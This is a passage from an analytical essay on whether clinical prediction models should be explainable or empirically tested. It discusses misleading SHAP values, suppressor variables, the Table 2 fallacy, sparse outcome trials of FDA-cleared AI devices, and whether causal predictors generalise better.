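A hospital could meet Krishnan's complaint about vagueness fairly easily by requiring a points score with at most ten items, which is a definite standard. The argument about means is harder to answer, because the hospital would still have to say what the ten-item limit is for. But checking a model directly works only if somebody knows what to check. The pneumonia models of the 1990s would probably have passed a comparison of predicted and observed deaths among asthmatic patients, and the researchers noticed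 the danger because they could read a rule. Krishnan's paper, as Pedeferri notes, disclaims "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### Explanation and evidence in medicine

Alex John London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, argues for testing. He thinks people expect experts to explain their advice because they are picturing a field like structural engineering. Engineers can say why a bridge will hold because they know the relevant causes almost completely. Doctors seldom understand causes that well. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood after prescribing it for half a century.

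Where doctors did have an explanation, it sometimes led them to harm patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most have some theory behind them.

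London concludes that careful testing deserves more confidence than a convincing explanation when causal knowledge is incomplete. He wants regulators to limit a model to the tasks for which developers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would test the model on data from several places, find out where it fails, and compare it with usual care in prospective trials. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

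He applies this to the asthma case. The pneumonia model was right about who would die under usual care, and a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than that. It was wrong only for deciding whom to send home, a use nobody had validated. He describes the model correctly, but the researchers intended to use it to choose whom to treat at home, and their test data did not reveal the problem. A trial of the admission policy could also have revealed the mistake, but only after sending some asthmatic patients home.

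The failed medical theories also prove less than London suggests. They show that nobody should trust a treatment just because its rationale sounds right, or a model just because its weights look sensible. But a rationale can still help before testing, as when drug companies use theories to decide which compounds are worth a trial. Cinà and colleagues propose using explanations the same way, so that developers could discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They add that nobody has to choose between testing a model and explaining it.

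*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments in 34 publications and treats London as the leading figure on one side of this debate. It finds no consensus and no trend towards either side, but leans towards London and gives a mathematical reason. Explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This holds for the best models that could exist, but developers have to find a good one from limited data, and restricting the choice of models can then improve predictions, as Shmueli's formula in the first section shows.

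### Believing a reliable program

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the testing view a philosophical basis. They first object that a doctor who uses one program to explain another still needs a reason to believe the explainer, which is usually just as hard to follow as the original.

This is a good argument against relying on an untested explainer. It does not apply to a points score, which has no second program to explain it, or to an explainer that has passed tests like those in the previous section.

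Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, a doctor could trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable dosing program without knowing how the program reached it. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources: checks of the program's answers against known solutions and experimental data, analyses of whether its results are artefacts of its assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

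None of the four checks has to include patient outcomes. A program could pass them all by finding tumours very accurately, yet lead to needless operations because many of those tumours would never have caused illness. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. London's standard of trials on clinically meaningful outcomes is therefore stricter than Durán and Jongsma's. Véliz and colleagues also point out an inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma say their account does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a program is reliable.

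### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Grote describes the position as a consistency argument. If doctors may use a drug that trials have shown to work, even though nobody knows its mechanism, they may use an opaque model on the same terms. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol. Researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain, but people trust it because of the institutions that test and approve medicines.

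The comparison with drugs shows that not knowing how a model works is no reason, on its own, to reject one that has done well in trials. It gives weaker support to the claim that a trial can establish as much about a model as about a drug. A drug trial tests a fixed dose of a fixed substance. Results can still differ elsewhere, because trials often leave out older or sicker patients, as London admits. But a model can also fail because a hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different kinds of patients. Grote argues that claims about a model's performance therefore carry over to new places less well than a drug's effects do. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

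A model's performance can also change over time in one place. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that learns to diagnose serious cancer more readily in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes. Suppose one in ten local patients with doubtful scans has serious cancer, and the model flags 90% of patients with serious cancer and 10% of those without it. Half of the flags are then correct. If the closure lowers the proportion with serious cancer to one in a hundred, only about 8% of the flags are correct. The hospital may not notice, because patients who have unnecessary surgery will seem to have been cured.

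A prediction also differs from a pill because it does nothing until someone acts on it, whereas aspirin, once swallowed, works much the same whatever the doctor thinks of it. A trial of a model therefore tests the model together with the doctors, the risk at which they decide to treat and the treatments they have available. Cinà and colleagues think an X-ray machine is a better comparison than a drug, since hospitals let only trained specialists operate one because its users need to know how it can go wrong.

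Even with drugs, knowing the mechanism helps when a patient differs from those in the trials. A doctor who knows that the kidneys remove a drug will be careful with the dose in kidney failure, even if the trials included no such patients. Models are used in untested conditions more often than drugs are, so knowing what they rely on is more useful. Someone who could see a term for the factory's postcode in a model would know to question it when the factory closed.

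The 2025 review argues that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, which requires good documentation but no explanation of the output. That would help with age or ethnicity, but not with a factory that nobody documented. The documentation is also usually missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market by 2023 and found demographic characteristics for only 31.

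### Errors in rare groups

Suppose a model is right for only half of patients with a condition that affects one person in 200, and for 95% of other patients. In a trial of 2,000 people, about ten would have the condition, and the model would be wrong about five of them. This would lower its overall accuracy from 95% to about 94.8%, which nobody would notice. Anyone who looked at those ten patients separately would see the problem, but they would have to pick that group out of hundreds of possible ones. A clean result would be only weak reassurance, because a model that made no errors in ten such patients could still have a true error rate as high as 26% in the group, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

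Babic, Cohen and Savulescu imagine a simple, transparent formula for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a formula is not enough to make people trust it, since anyone who read this one would trust it less. Their example also shows, unintentionally, that reading a formula can reveal an unfair rule that would be hard to find from outcomes. A researcher would need data on many patients with red sports cars, and would have to think of recording what patients drive.

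Inspecting a model's terms is practical only when the formula is short. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and one of them could have been a term for sports cars that nobody looked at. When a model is too large to read, testing it by subgroup is better protection, though imperfect.

### Consent and responsibility

Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable result is enough to decide what a doctor should do. Their *Response to our reviewers* gives the example of a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups want to put safety first, and an explanation of the model would not show them which risk is worse.

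Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque model can hide such choices. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient cannot tell whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. The patient's consent is then less informed than it seems. Durán and Jongsma reply that the trouble comes from offering only one option, and that the software should list several with their risks and side effects. The 2025 review adds that patients already consent to treatment for "idiopathic" diseases, whose causes are unknown.

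These replies work well for a model that only predicts. A patient who hears that the risk of death is 10% with an operation and 15% without it can apply their own values, and mainly needs to know how accurate such figures have been for similar people. A ranked list of treatments is different, because any ranking assumes some view of what matters most. The patient then needs to know what the program was told to maximise, such as survival or comfort, but the developers can state this in a sentence without anyone reading the model's weights.

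Patients may also want to challenge a decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that, for a reliable model, the reasons that justify a decision matter and the reasons that moved the decision-maker do not. On this view, someone who loses a place in the queue for a kidney needs to hear why the distribution is fair. Taylor, a philosopher who doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want from them, also recommends judging their decisions by outcomes. But a patient who accepts the rules may still believe that the program made a mistake in their case, and showing that the overall pattern is fair doesn't address that complaint. According to the 2025 review, the patient can still question the doctor who made the final decision, though this helps only if the doctor had some reason beyond the score.

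Another objection is that doctors cannot take responsibility for a result they do not understand. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though few could explain how one works. The comparison is incomplete because a radiologist can often see that a scan has gone wrong, for example when the patient has moved and blurred the picture, but a doctor cannot tell whether a predicted risk of 30% is right just by looking at it.

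Grote makes a related point about disagreement. A doctor who thinks the model is mistaken has to decide whether to override it, and cannot easily do so without knowing whether it relied on anything medically sensible. The 2025 review answers that the prediction is only one part of the doctor's assessment. That is reasonable when the doctor has other strong evidence. In a rare disease, where both the doctor and the model have seen few cases, the doctor may have little else to go on. A short list of conditions under which tests showed the model to be unreliable would help here, and so would a formula that the doctor could follow. (What the law requires of doctors is a separate question.)

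### How much testing there has been

All of this assumes that someone has done the tests. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They followed the links on the FDA's summary pages to a public trial register, then searched for publications.

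| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Assessed on outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row covers outcomes such as death, serious illness and the ability to carry out daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 had a main outcome such as diagnostic accuracy, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, three of them by race or ethnicity. Five of the 12 trials of heart devices excluded pregnant women. These trials would therefore be poor at finding the errors in small groups that worry critics of opaque models.

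Abulibdeh and colleagues' title somewhat overstates their finding. They call the 34 trials prospective, but their own breakdown lists four as retrospective. They acknowledge that their method misses unregistered studies and companies' private ones, and other counts suggest that it misses many. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found prospective data for 53 of its 691 devices. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) found reports of a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of its devices, while Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 0.3% of radiology devices to one.

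These other counts are still discouraging. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found only six randomised trials, and no clinical testing was reported for 22.8% of the orthopaedic devices. Some devices, such as software that only speeds up image processing, may not need a trial of patient outcomes. On London's view, a program that recommends which patients to treat does need one, but most such programs seem not to have had one.

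London wanted regulators to demand the missing tests, so their absence does not refute his argument. But without them, a hospital cannot defend an opaque model by pointing out that nobody understands how paracetamol works. A readable formula would not make up for the missing trial either. More than half of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. An outside test, which did not require interpreting the model, found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

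Abulibdeh and colleagues want developers to test a device on varied past data before clearance, then in a prospective study of at least 500 people. After clearance, they want a trial of at least 2,000 people at several hospitals, with results for each subgroup. Even a trial of 2,000 may be too small. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each arm, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level. Reliable comparisons between subgroups would take many more. Software also changes quickly, so the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time a trial ends.

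## Whether a weight or attribution says anything about the disease

A trial can show whether a model helps patients without showing what its weights mean. Researchers and doctors still interpret the weights, often hoping to learn about the disease. These interpretations are easiest to check in a simulation, where the programmer knows what causes what. Carriero and colleagues built a simulation based on the kidney-disease diagram from the first section.

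### An accurate model with misleading SHAP values

Carriero and colleagues simulated records for 20,000 hospital patients and fitted boosted trees to predict kidney disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. They left out diabetes, which causes both insulin use and kidney disease, as a hospital would have to if it had never recorded it. The model had an AUC of 0.80 and good calibration on 100,000 new simulated patients, but its SHAP values gave a poor picture of what causes kidney disease.

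| Input | Role in the simulation | What the SHAP values showed | Causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | No effect on the kidneys | Ranked first, with higher predicted risk for users | Diabetes is an unmeasured confounder |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients had lower predicted risk | Hospital admission is a collider |
| Smoking | Raises the risk through hypertension | Ranked last | Hypertension is a mediator |

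Smoking ranks last because the model already uses hypertension status as an input. In this diagram, two people with the same hypertension status have the same risk whether or not they smoke, so smoking adds nothing to the prediction. This does not mean that smoking is harmless.

The credit smoking gets also depends on the version of SHAP. Suppose half of all patients smoke, and 75% of smokers have hypertension compared with 25% of non-smokers. A model ignores smoking and predicts a 30% risk for patients with hypertension and 10% for those without it, so the average prediction is 20%. For a smoker with hypertension, the common version of SHAP gives hypertension 10 percentage points and smoking none. Another version fills in missing inputs from similar patients. Knowing only that someone smokes raises the expected prediction to 25%, so smoking gets 2.5 points and hypertension 7.5. *Local Additive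 Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rare in patient records.

The result for age comes from studying only people in hospital. Suppose kidney disease affects 50 of 1,000 young people and 100 of 1,000 old people, and the hospital admits 30 of the 50 and 80 of the 100. It also admits 45 of the other 950 young people and 320 of the other 900 old people, for unrelated reasons. Kidney disease then affects 30 of the 75 young inpatients (40%) and 80 of the 400 old inpatients (20%), so it is half as common among the old in the hospital's records, although it is twice as common among them in the population.

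Insulin ranks first because it is the model's only clue to who has diabetes. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would probably stop mattering if the model had diabetes as an input, but a simulation gives some reason for doubt. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Advertising had no effect on renewal, and the model had both causes of advertising as inputs, but advertising still ranked among the top three. This happened because boosted trees favour simple models, and advertising summarised several real causes of renewal in one variable. A hospital model might also keep using insulin as a sign of severe or long-standing diabetes, even if it had a yes-no entry for diabetes.

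Dillon and colleagues also describe when a predictive model recovers an input's causal effect. The input must be independent of the other inputs and of every unmeasured confounder. In their simulation, the state of the economy met this condition, and its SHAP values followed its true effect. A randomly assigned treatment would also meet it, but few other inputs in a medical record do.

The kidney model gives older patients a lower risk, but this is not a fault when the model is used for inpatients, because its predictions for them are accurate. A doctor who rejected the model because of this pattern would lose those predictions. Carriero and colleagues warn that an unexpected sign does not necessarily mean a model is working badly. The same pattern would be a serious fault in a general practice, where kidney disease is more common in older patients. As with asthma in the pneumonia models,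 whether to keep the pattern depends on what the hospital will use the prediction for.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Readers can easily make the same mistakes with transparent models. In many medical papers, the first table describes the patients and the second lists the regression weights. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, a 2026 review, Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the term "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013. It refers to reading every weight in the second table as the effect of its variable and treating these effects as comparable.

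A reader can commit the fallacy even when every weight is accurate. Suppose hypertension adds 10 percentage points to a person's risk of kidney disease, and smoking directly adds 2. Smoking also raises the prevalence of hypertension from 20% to 50%. If nothing else confounds these relationships, a regression of risk on both inputs gives hypertension a weight of 10 and smoking a weight of 2.

The 10 is the total effect of hypertension, because the regression adjusts for smoking, its only confounder. The 2 is only the part of smoking's effect that doesn't act through hypertension. The extra hypertension among smokers adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so the total effect of smoking is 5. A reader who compares the two rows will think hypertension does five times as much harm as smoking, when it does twice as much. Removing hypertension from the regression would give the total effect of smoking, but the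 table would then have no figure for hypertension.

*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a 2025 primer for stroke researchers, advises that in a study of one treatment, the weights of the adjustment variables are not worth reporting because only the treatment's weight bears on the causal question. Developers of prediction models can't follow this advice. They have to publish every weight so that others can calculate and check predictions, even though readers may mistake those weights for causal effects.

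Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, found that 46 (26%) of 180 observational studies mixed up prediction and causation. The studies were published in January 2018 in top-ranked journals from six medical fields. The rate was 38% among the 47 prediction studies, where the usual mistake was to interpret predictors as causes. It was 22% among the 127 causal studies, mainly because researchers had chosen which variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome.

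One of the studies developed a score for the risk of dementia over 5, 10 and 20 years. Its developers picked the inputs by statistical significance, then wrote that a higher body mass index "demonstrated some protective effects" and that the score would help people prevent or delay dementia. But early dementia may make people lose weight, in which case gaining weight would not protect them from it.

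Ramspek and colleagues applied a strict standard. They also counted a heart study that found inflammation markers to be good predictors and proposed that future research test them as treatment targets. That seems a reasonable use of a prediction model. In *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, Komatsu (2026) defends this kind of exploratory work in medicine if researchers treat the results as hypotheses and check them in independent data. One reviewer also made most of the 180 judgements, consulting a second on 15. The 38% is therefore a rough figure, but the dementia score shows that the mistake can affect the advice patients are given.

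Ordinary vocabulary makes this mistake easier to make. Arnold and colleagues point to the term "risk factor", which can mean either a cause or only a predictor. They also describe a high-profile study that found less cardiovascular disease among people who walked or cycled to work, and therefore recommended policies to encourage active commuting. Active commuting may well be good for the heart, but fitter people are also more likely to cycle, and the association alone cannot separate these two explanations.

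### Inputs that have no association with the outcome

A large weight does not, in general, mean that the input and the disease go together, let alone that the input causes the disease. In the kidney simulation, insulin and the disease do go together, since people who take insulin have more kidney disease.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, state what the cautious reading assumes and call it the statistical association property. A method has the property if, whenever it gives an input a non-zero importance, that input is statistically associated with the outcome:

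eⱼ ≠ 0 implies that Xⱼ and Y are not independent

Here eⱼ is the importance of input Xⱼ, and Y is the outcome. In practice "non-zero" means larger than chance would produce. Haufe and colleagues show with two inputs that the weights of a linear model lack the property:

X₁ = Y + N₁

X₂ = N₂

Y is +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for those without it, with half the patients in each group. N₁ and N₂ are noise with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The first input might be a measurement that responds to the disease, and the second, X₂, one that picks up only the interference affecting both. Diagnosing the disease from X₂ alone would be no better than guessing.

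But X₂ is useful for cleaning up X₁. The best estimate of N₁ from X₂ is 0.8 × √0.8/√0.5 × X₂, or about 1.01 × X₂, and the best linear model subtracts it:

X₁ − 1.01 × X₂

Multiplying both weights by the same number does not change any diagnosis, so Haufe and colleagues scale them to make their squares add up to 1, which gives about 0.70 and −0.71. The weight with the larger magnitude, −0.71, belongs to the input that has no association with the disease. The model uses this input to estimate the noise in the other one and subtract it, which lowers the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and the proportion of wrong diagnoses from 13% to 3%.

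X₂ is a suppressor variable, like breakfast in the blood glucose example. Haufe and colleagues' clinical case is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a high reading means more in a young patient than in an old one. Some invented figures show the effect:

| | High blood pressure | Normal blood pressure | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
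| Younger | 160 of 240 have the disease (67%) | 40 of 760 (5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Older | 190 of 570 (33%) | 10 of 430 (2%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The disease is equally common in both age groups. But a model that predicts well from age and blood pressure has to give an older patient a lower risk than a younger patient with the same blood pressure. Age therefore gets a negative weight, and a doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that older people in the data had less disease.

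*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with sex. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) If the normal level of a blood marker is higher in men, a model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the difference, so sex gets a weight even if the disease is equally common in men and women. An auditor who saw the weight might delete sex from the model to make it fairer, but the model would then diagnose too many men and too few women.

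Post hoc explanations have the same problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how a range of popular methods treat the two-input example and found that most give X₂ some importance. Haufe and colleagues list LIME and the usual versions of SHAP among the methods affected. Tests that remove an input and check whether predictions get worse cannot catch the error either, because removing X₂ does make them worse. Such tests can show that a model uses an input, but not that the input is associated with the disease.

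### Repairs to the method, and limits of the criterion

The causal variants of Shapley values described earlier can exclude suppressors, but they need a causal diagram. Haufe and colleagues recommend a method called Pattern, which needs only the data. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the two-input example, the output contains none of the noise that can be predicted from X₂, so the covariance for X₂ is zero.

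*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this to single predictions by opaque models. Its example is a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one part of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected part to remove noise. Ordinary explanations may highlight both parts, and a doctor could wrongly suspect the healthy one. The paper's method, PatternLocal, fits a simple model around one patient, as LIME does, and then calculates how each input varies with that model's output among similar patients. On synthetic images where the right answer was known, PatternLocal consistently produced fewer false attributions than the alternatives.

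These methods are useful when an explanation would otherwise point to the wrong part of the brain. For a hospital record with a few dozen inputs, counting the cases in each age group is a simpler way to find out whether older patients have more disease, and it requires no model.

The statistical association property is also too strict for some purposes. Suppose a disease affects everyone who carries exactly one of two gene variants, and nobody else. If half the population carries each variant independently, then half of the people with the first variant have the disease, and so do half of those without it. Neither variant is associated with the disease on its own, so a method with the property would have to give both zero importance, even though together they predict the disease perfectly. An exact balance like this must be rare in medicine, but researchers hope to use these methods to discover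 interactions between genes, among other things.

An effective treatment can fail the same test. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses an example from Edward Simpson in which 20 of 40 treated patients die and so do 6 of 12 untreated ones. Treatment and death are unrelated overall, but the death rate is lower with treatment among both men (38% versus 43%) and women (56% versus 60%). Women were more likely both to get the treatment and to die, which hid the benefit. Once the regression includes sex, the treatment gets a negative weight in predicting death.

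Age in the blood-pressure table and treatment in Simpson's example both show no association with the outcome at first and a negative one after adjustment. The adjusted figure for age is a correction to a blood-pressure reading, while the one for treatment, if sex is the only confounder, is the treatment's effect. A reader cannot calculate from either table which kind of figure it contains, and Haufe and colleagues themselves say that interpreting even simple models requires knowledge of how the data arose.

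### What it means to describe the data

Carriero and colleagues' view that explanations describe the data needs a qualification because of suppressor variables. The negative weight for age does describe the patients in the table, since older patients have less disease than younger ones with the same blood pressure. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues make the general point that a suppressor is independent of the outcome but becomes dependent on it once the other input is known. The weight is therefore a correct description as long as it is read as a comparison between patients with the same blood pressure.

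In one example, Carriero and colleagues start by asking which characteristics are more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it. They write that, for a prediction model, this descriptive question can be reformulated as asking which characteristics contribute to the prediction. But the two questions can have different answers. A suppressor variable contributes to the prediction without being more common in either group. In their simulation, smoking is associated with kidney disease but contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

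The weight on one input compares patients who match on all the others, which gets harder to keep in mind as models grow. With two inputs, a doctor can picture patients of different ages who have the same blood pressure. With forty, the patients must match on the other thirty-nine, and the hospital may never have treated two such people. If it hasn't, the weight depends partly on the form of the equation, which makes up for the missing data.

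### Evidence that connects a model to a disease

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when a model fails to teach people about the world, the obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She thinks opacity, which people blame instead, matters much less.

Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, which anyone can follow. Two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows that mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they did. Although the model was transparent, it could help explain real cities only after surveys, years later, gave some evidence that people choose homes this way.

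She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to melanoma, so Sullivan thinks the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about who is ill. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
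- A third network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, with an AUC of 0.91 for men when it had five pictures of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones.

All three are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why people learn more from the first than from the last. Researchers could strengthen the link for Deep Patient with further statistical models, long-term studies or clinical trials.

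The comparison shows that opening up a model would not be enough, but it is less convincing as an argument that opacity hardly matters. Doctors also knew a great deal about how lung disease looks on an X-ray, yet some of the covid-19 networks relied on the letter "R" in the corner of the film. Background knowledge about lungs supports a network's diagnosis only if the network bases that diagnosis on the lungs in the image. Sullivan partly allows for this, since she wants tests such as saliency maps to rule out obvious proxies. In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that when mistakes would have serious consequences, people should demand both stronger outside evidence and more transparency. Most clinical decisions seem to meet that condition.

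Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues instead that researchers lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the patterns a machine-learning model has found. Schelling invented his rule for moving coins, but a machine-learning model is trained on data, so it already has an empirical connection to the world.

This fits insulin well but age less well. Nobody doubts that insulin users in the hospital's records had more kidney disease, and the open question is why. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, the pattern for age is real among inpatients but reversed in everyone else, so a researcher studying kidney disease in the population would also need to know whether the data represent that population. A doctor has reason to ask for evidence about both what causes a pattern and whether the data represent the population.

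### From a model to a claim about patients

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) sets out conditions under which an opaque model can answer a question about the world. It distinguishes two reasons for studying a model. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves, even on patients who could not exist, while a scientist wants to learn about real patients and can ignore the model's behaviour on impossible ones. Freiesleben and colleagues think many disputes over explanation methods come from confusing these aims, and they advise scientists to audit a model thoroughly before trying to learn anything from it.

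In a small regression that fits well, a single weight can represent something in the world. Freiesleben and colleagues predict Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades, on a scale of 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese. The weight is 0.77, which means that each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics. A neural network that uses all the information about the pupils cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights can be interpreted this way. Only the network as a whole represents the relationship between the pupils' characteristics and their grades, so scientists can learn from it only through its predictions.

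Their procedure has five steps, which the blood-pressure table can illustrate.

1. **State the question as a quantity.** "Is the disease related to age?" becomes the average risk among patients of each age, E[Y | age].
2. **Check that a perfect prediction model could answer it.** With the true risk for every combination of age and blood pressure, and the distribution of blood pressure at each age, one can calculate the risk at each age. "Does insulin damage the kidneys?" fails this step, because the same risks could arise whether it does or not.
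3. **Find a calculation that gives the answer when applied to the perfect model.** Here it is the average prediction for patients of a given age, using the blood pressures that people of that age really have.
4. **Estimate it from the actual model and a finite set of patients.**
5. **Work out the uncertainty.** Some comes from having few patients to average over, and some from the difference between the actual model and the perfect one.

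For younger patients, the third step gives 0.24 × 67% + 0.76 × 5%, or 20%. For older patients, it gives 0.57 × 33% + 0.43 × 2%, also 20%. The calculation correctly shows no association with age, even though the model relies on age.

A standard partial dependence plot gives a different result from the same model. It sets everyone's age to "younger" and averages the predictions over all 2,000 patients' blood pressures, then does the same with "older". The average is 30% for "younger" and 15% for "older". A doctor who read this plot as a description of patients would think the disease is twice as common in the young. The plot correctly describes the model, which might be what an auditor wants.

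Published explanations omit the fifth step more often than any other. In the grades example, the estimates were fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but could be far off outside that range, where there were few pupils. Most of the uncertainty came from the model rather than from the averaging, so refitting the model to other data could produce a noticeably different curve. Komatsu similarly warns that in medicine, two kinds of model fitted to the same patients can rank the inputs differently, and recommends comparing several models and refitting them to resampled data.

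The procedure assumes that the patients are independent draws from the population in question. If the question is about everyone, Carriero and colleagues' inpatients don't meet that assumption. The full margin of error also requires the learning algorithm to be right on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test. Even when all the assumptions hold, the answer is only an association. For a single input like age, counting cases would give the same association more simply. The procedure is more useful for questions about several measurements at once, where too few patients match exactly for a count to work.

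### What a clinician can say about one weight

The kidney model in the first section gives insulin a weight of 0.68. Since e^0.68 is about 1.97, the model gives insulin users nearly twice the odds of kidney disease of non-users, among patients without hypertension. A doctor might describe this result in several ways.

| What the clinician says | Does the weight support it? | Further evidence needed |
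|---|---|---|
| "For a patient without hypertension, the model predicts a higher risk if they take insulin." | Yes | None, because anyone can check the equation |
| "Among this hospital's patients without hypertension, those on insulin got kidney disease more often." | Yes, because this small model reproduces all four groups exactly | In a larger model, a comparison of predicted and observed risks in that group |
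| "Patients on insulin get kidney disease more often." | Not by itself, because a suppressor variable could have the same weight | A count of cases with and without insulin (here 24% and 13%) |
| "The same is true at other hospitals." | No | Records from those hospitals |
| "Insulin matters more than hypertension." | No, because the ranking can change with the other inputs | A definition of "matters", then several models refitted to resampled data |
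| "Someone should study whether insulin affects the kidneys." | Yes, as a hypothesis | A study designed to test it, since the same data cannot confirm it |
| "Insulin damages the kidneys." | No | A randomised trial, or a study that adjusts for diabetes and other confounders |
| "This patient's risk would fall if they stopped taking insulin." | No | An estimate of risk with and without insulin for patients like this one, and of the other harms of stopping |
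| "Insulin doesn't damage the kidneys, so the model must be wrong." | No, because a marker can predict well | A test of discrimination and calibration in new patients |

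## Whether restricting a model to causal variables helps or harms prediction

A marker can predict an outcome well in the hospital where developers found it and badly in another. Advocates of causal variables therefore claim that a model built on causes, besides being easier to interpret, should keep predicting well when patients or medical practice change. Researchers can test whether it does by counting its errors in new patients.

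### Why causes should keep predicting

Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, explain the idea with two predictors of Alzheimer's disease. The gene variant APOE ε4 is a cause of the disease, while a high level of tau protein in the spinal fluid is an effect of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers have the disease, and that tau is high in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. A person with high tau then has a 52% probability of having the disease in a town where 10% of people are carriers, and a 67% probability in a town where half are. A carrier's risk is 30% in both towns, because the way the gene leads to the disease does not depend on how common the gene is.

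This property, called invariance, means that the probability of an outcome given its causes stays the same when something intervenes on the other variables. The probability of a disease given its symptoms or test results can change. But markers do not always make a model's predictions unreliable. In the example, a model with both inputs gives a carrier with high tau a 77% risk in either town, because only the number of carriers changed and carrier status is one of the model's inputs.

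Invariance requires that the inputs include all the causes, or at least that the missing ones do not vary from place to place. It also requires that the process producing the outcome stays the same. The pneumonia models would have failed the second condition even if all their inputs were causes, because asthma is a cause of death whose effect changes when patients are treated at home.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, write the theoretical guarantee as

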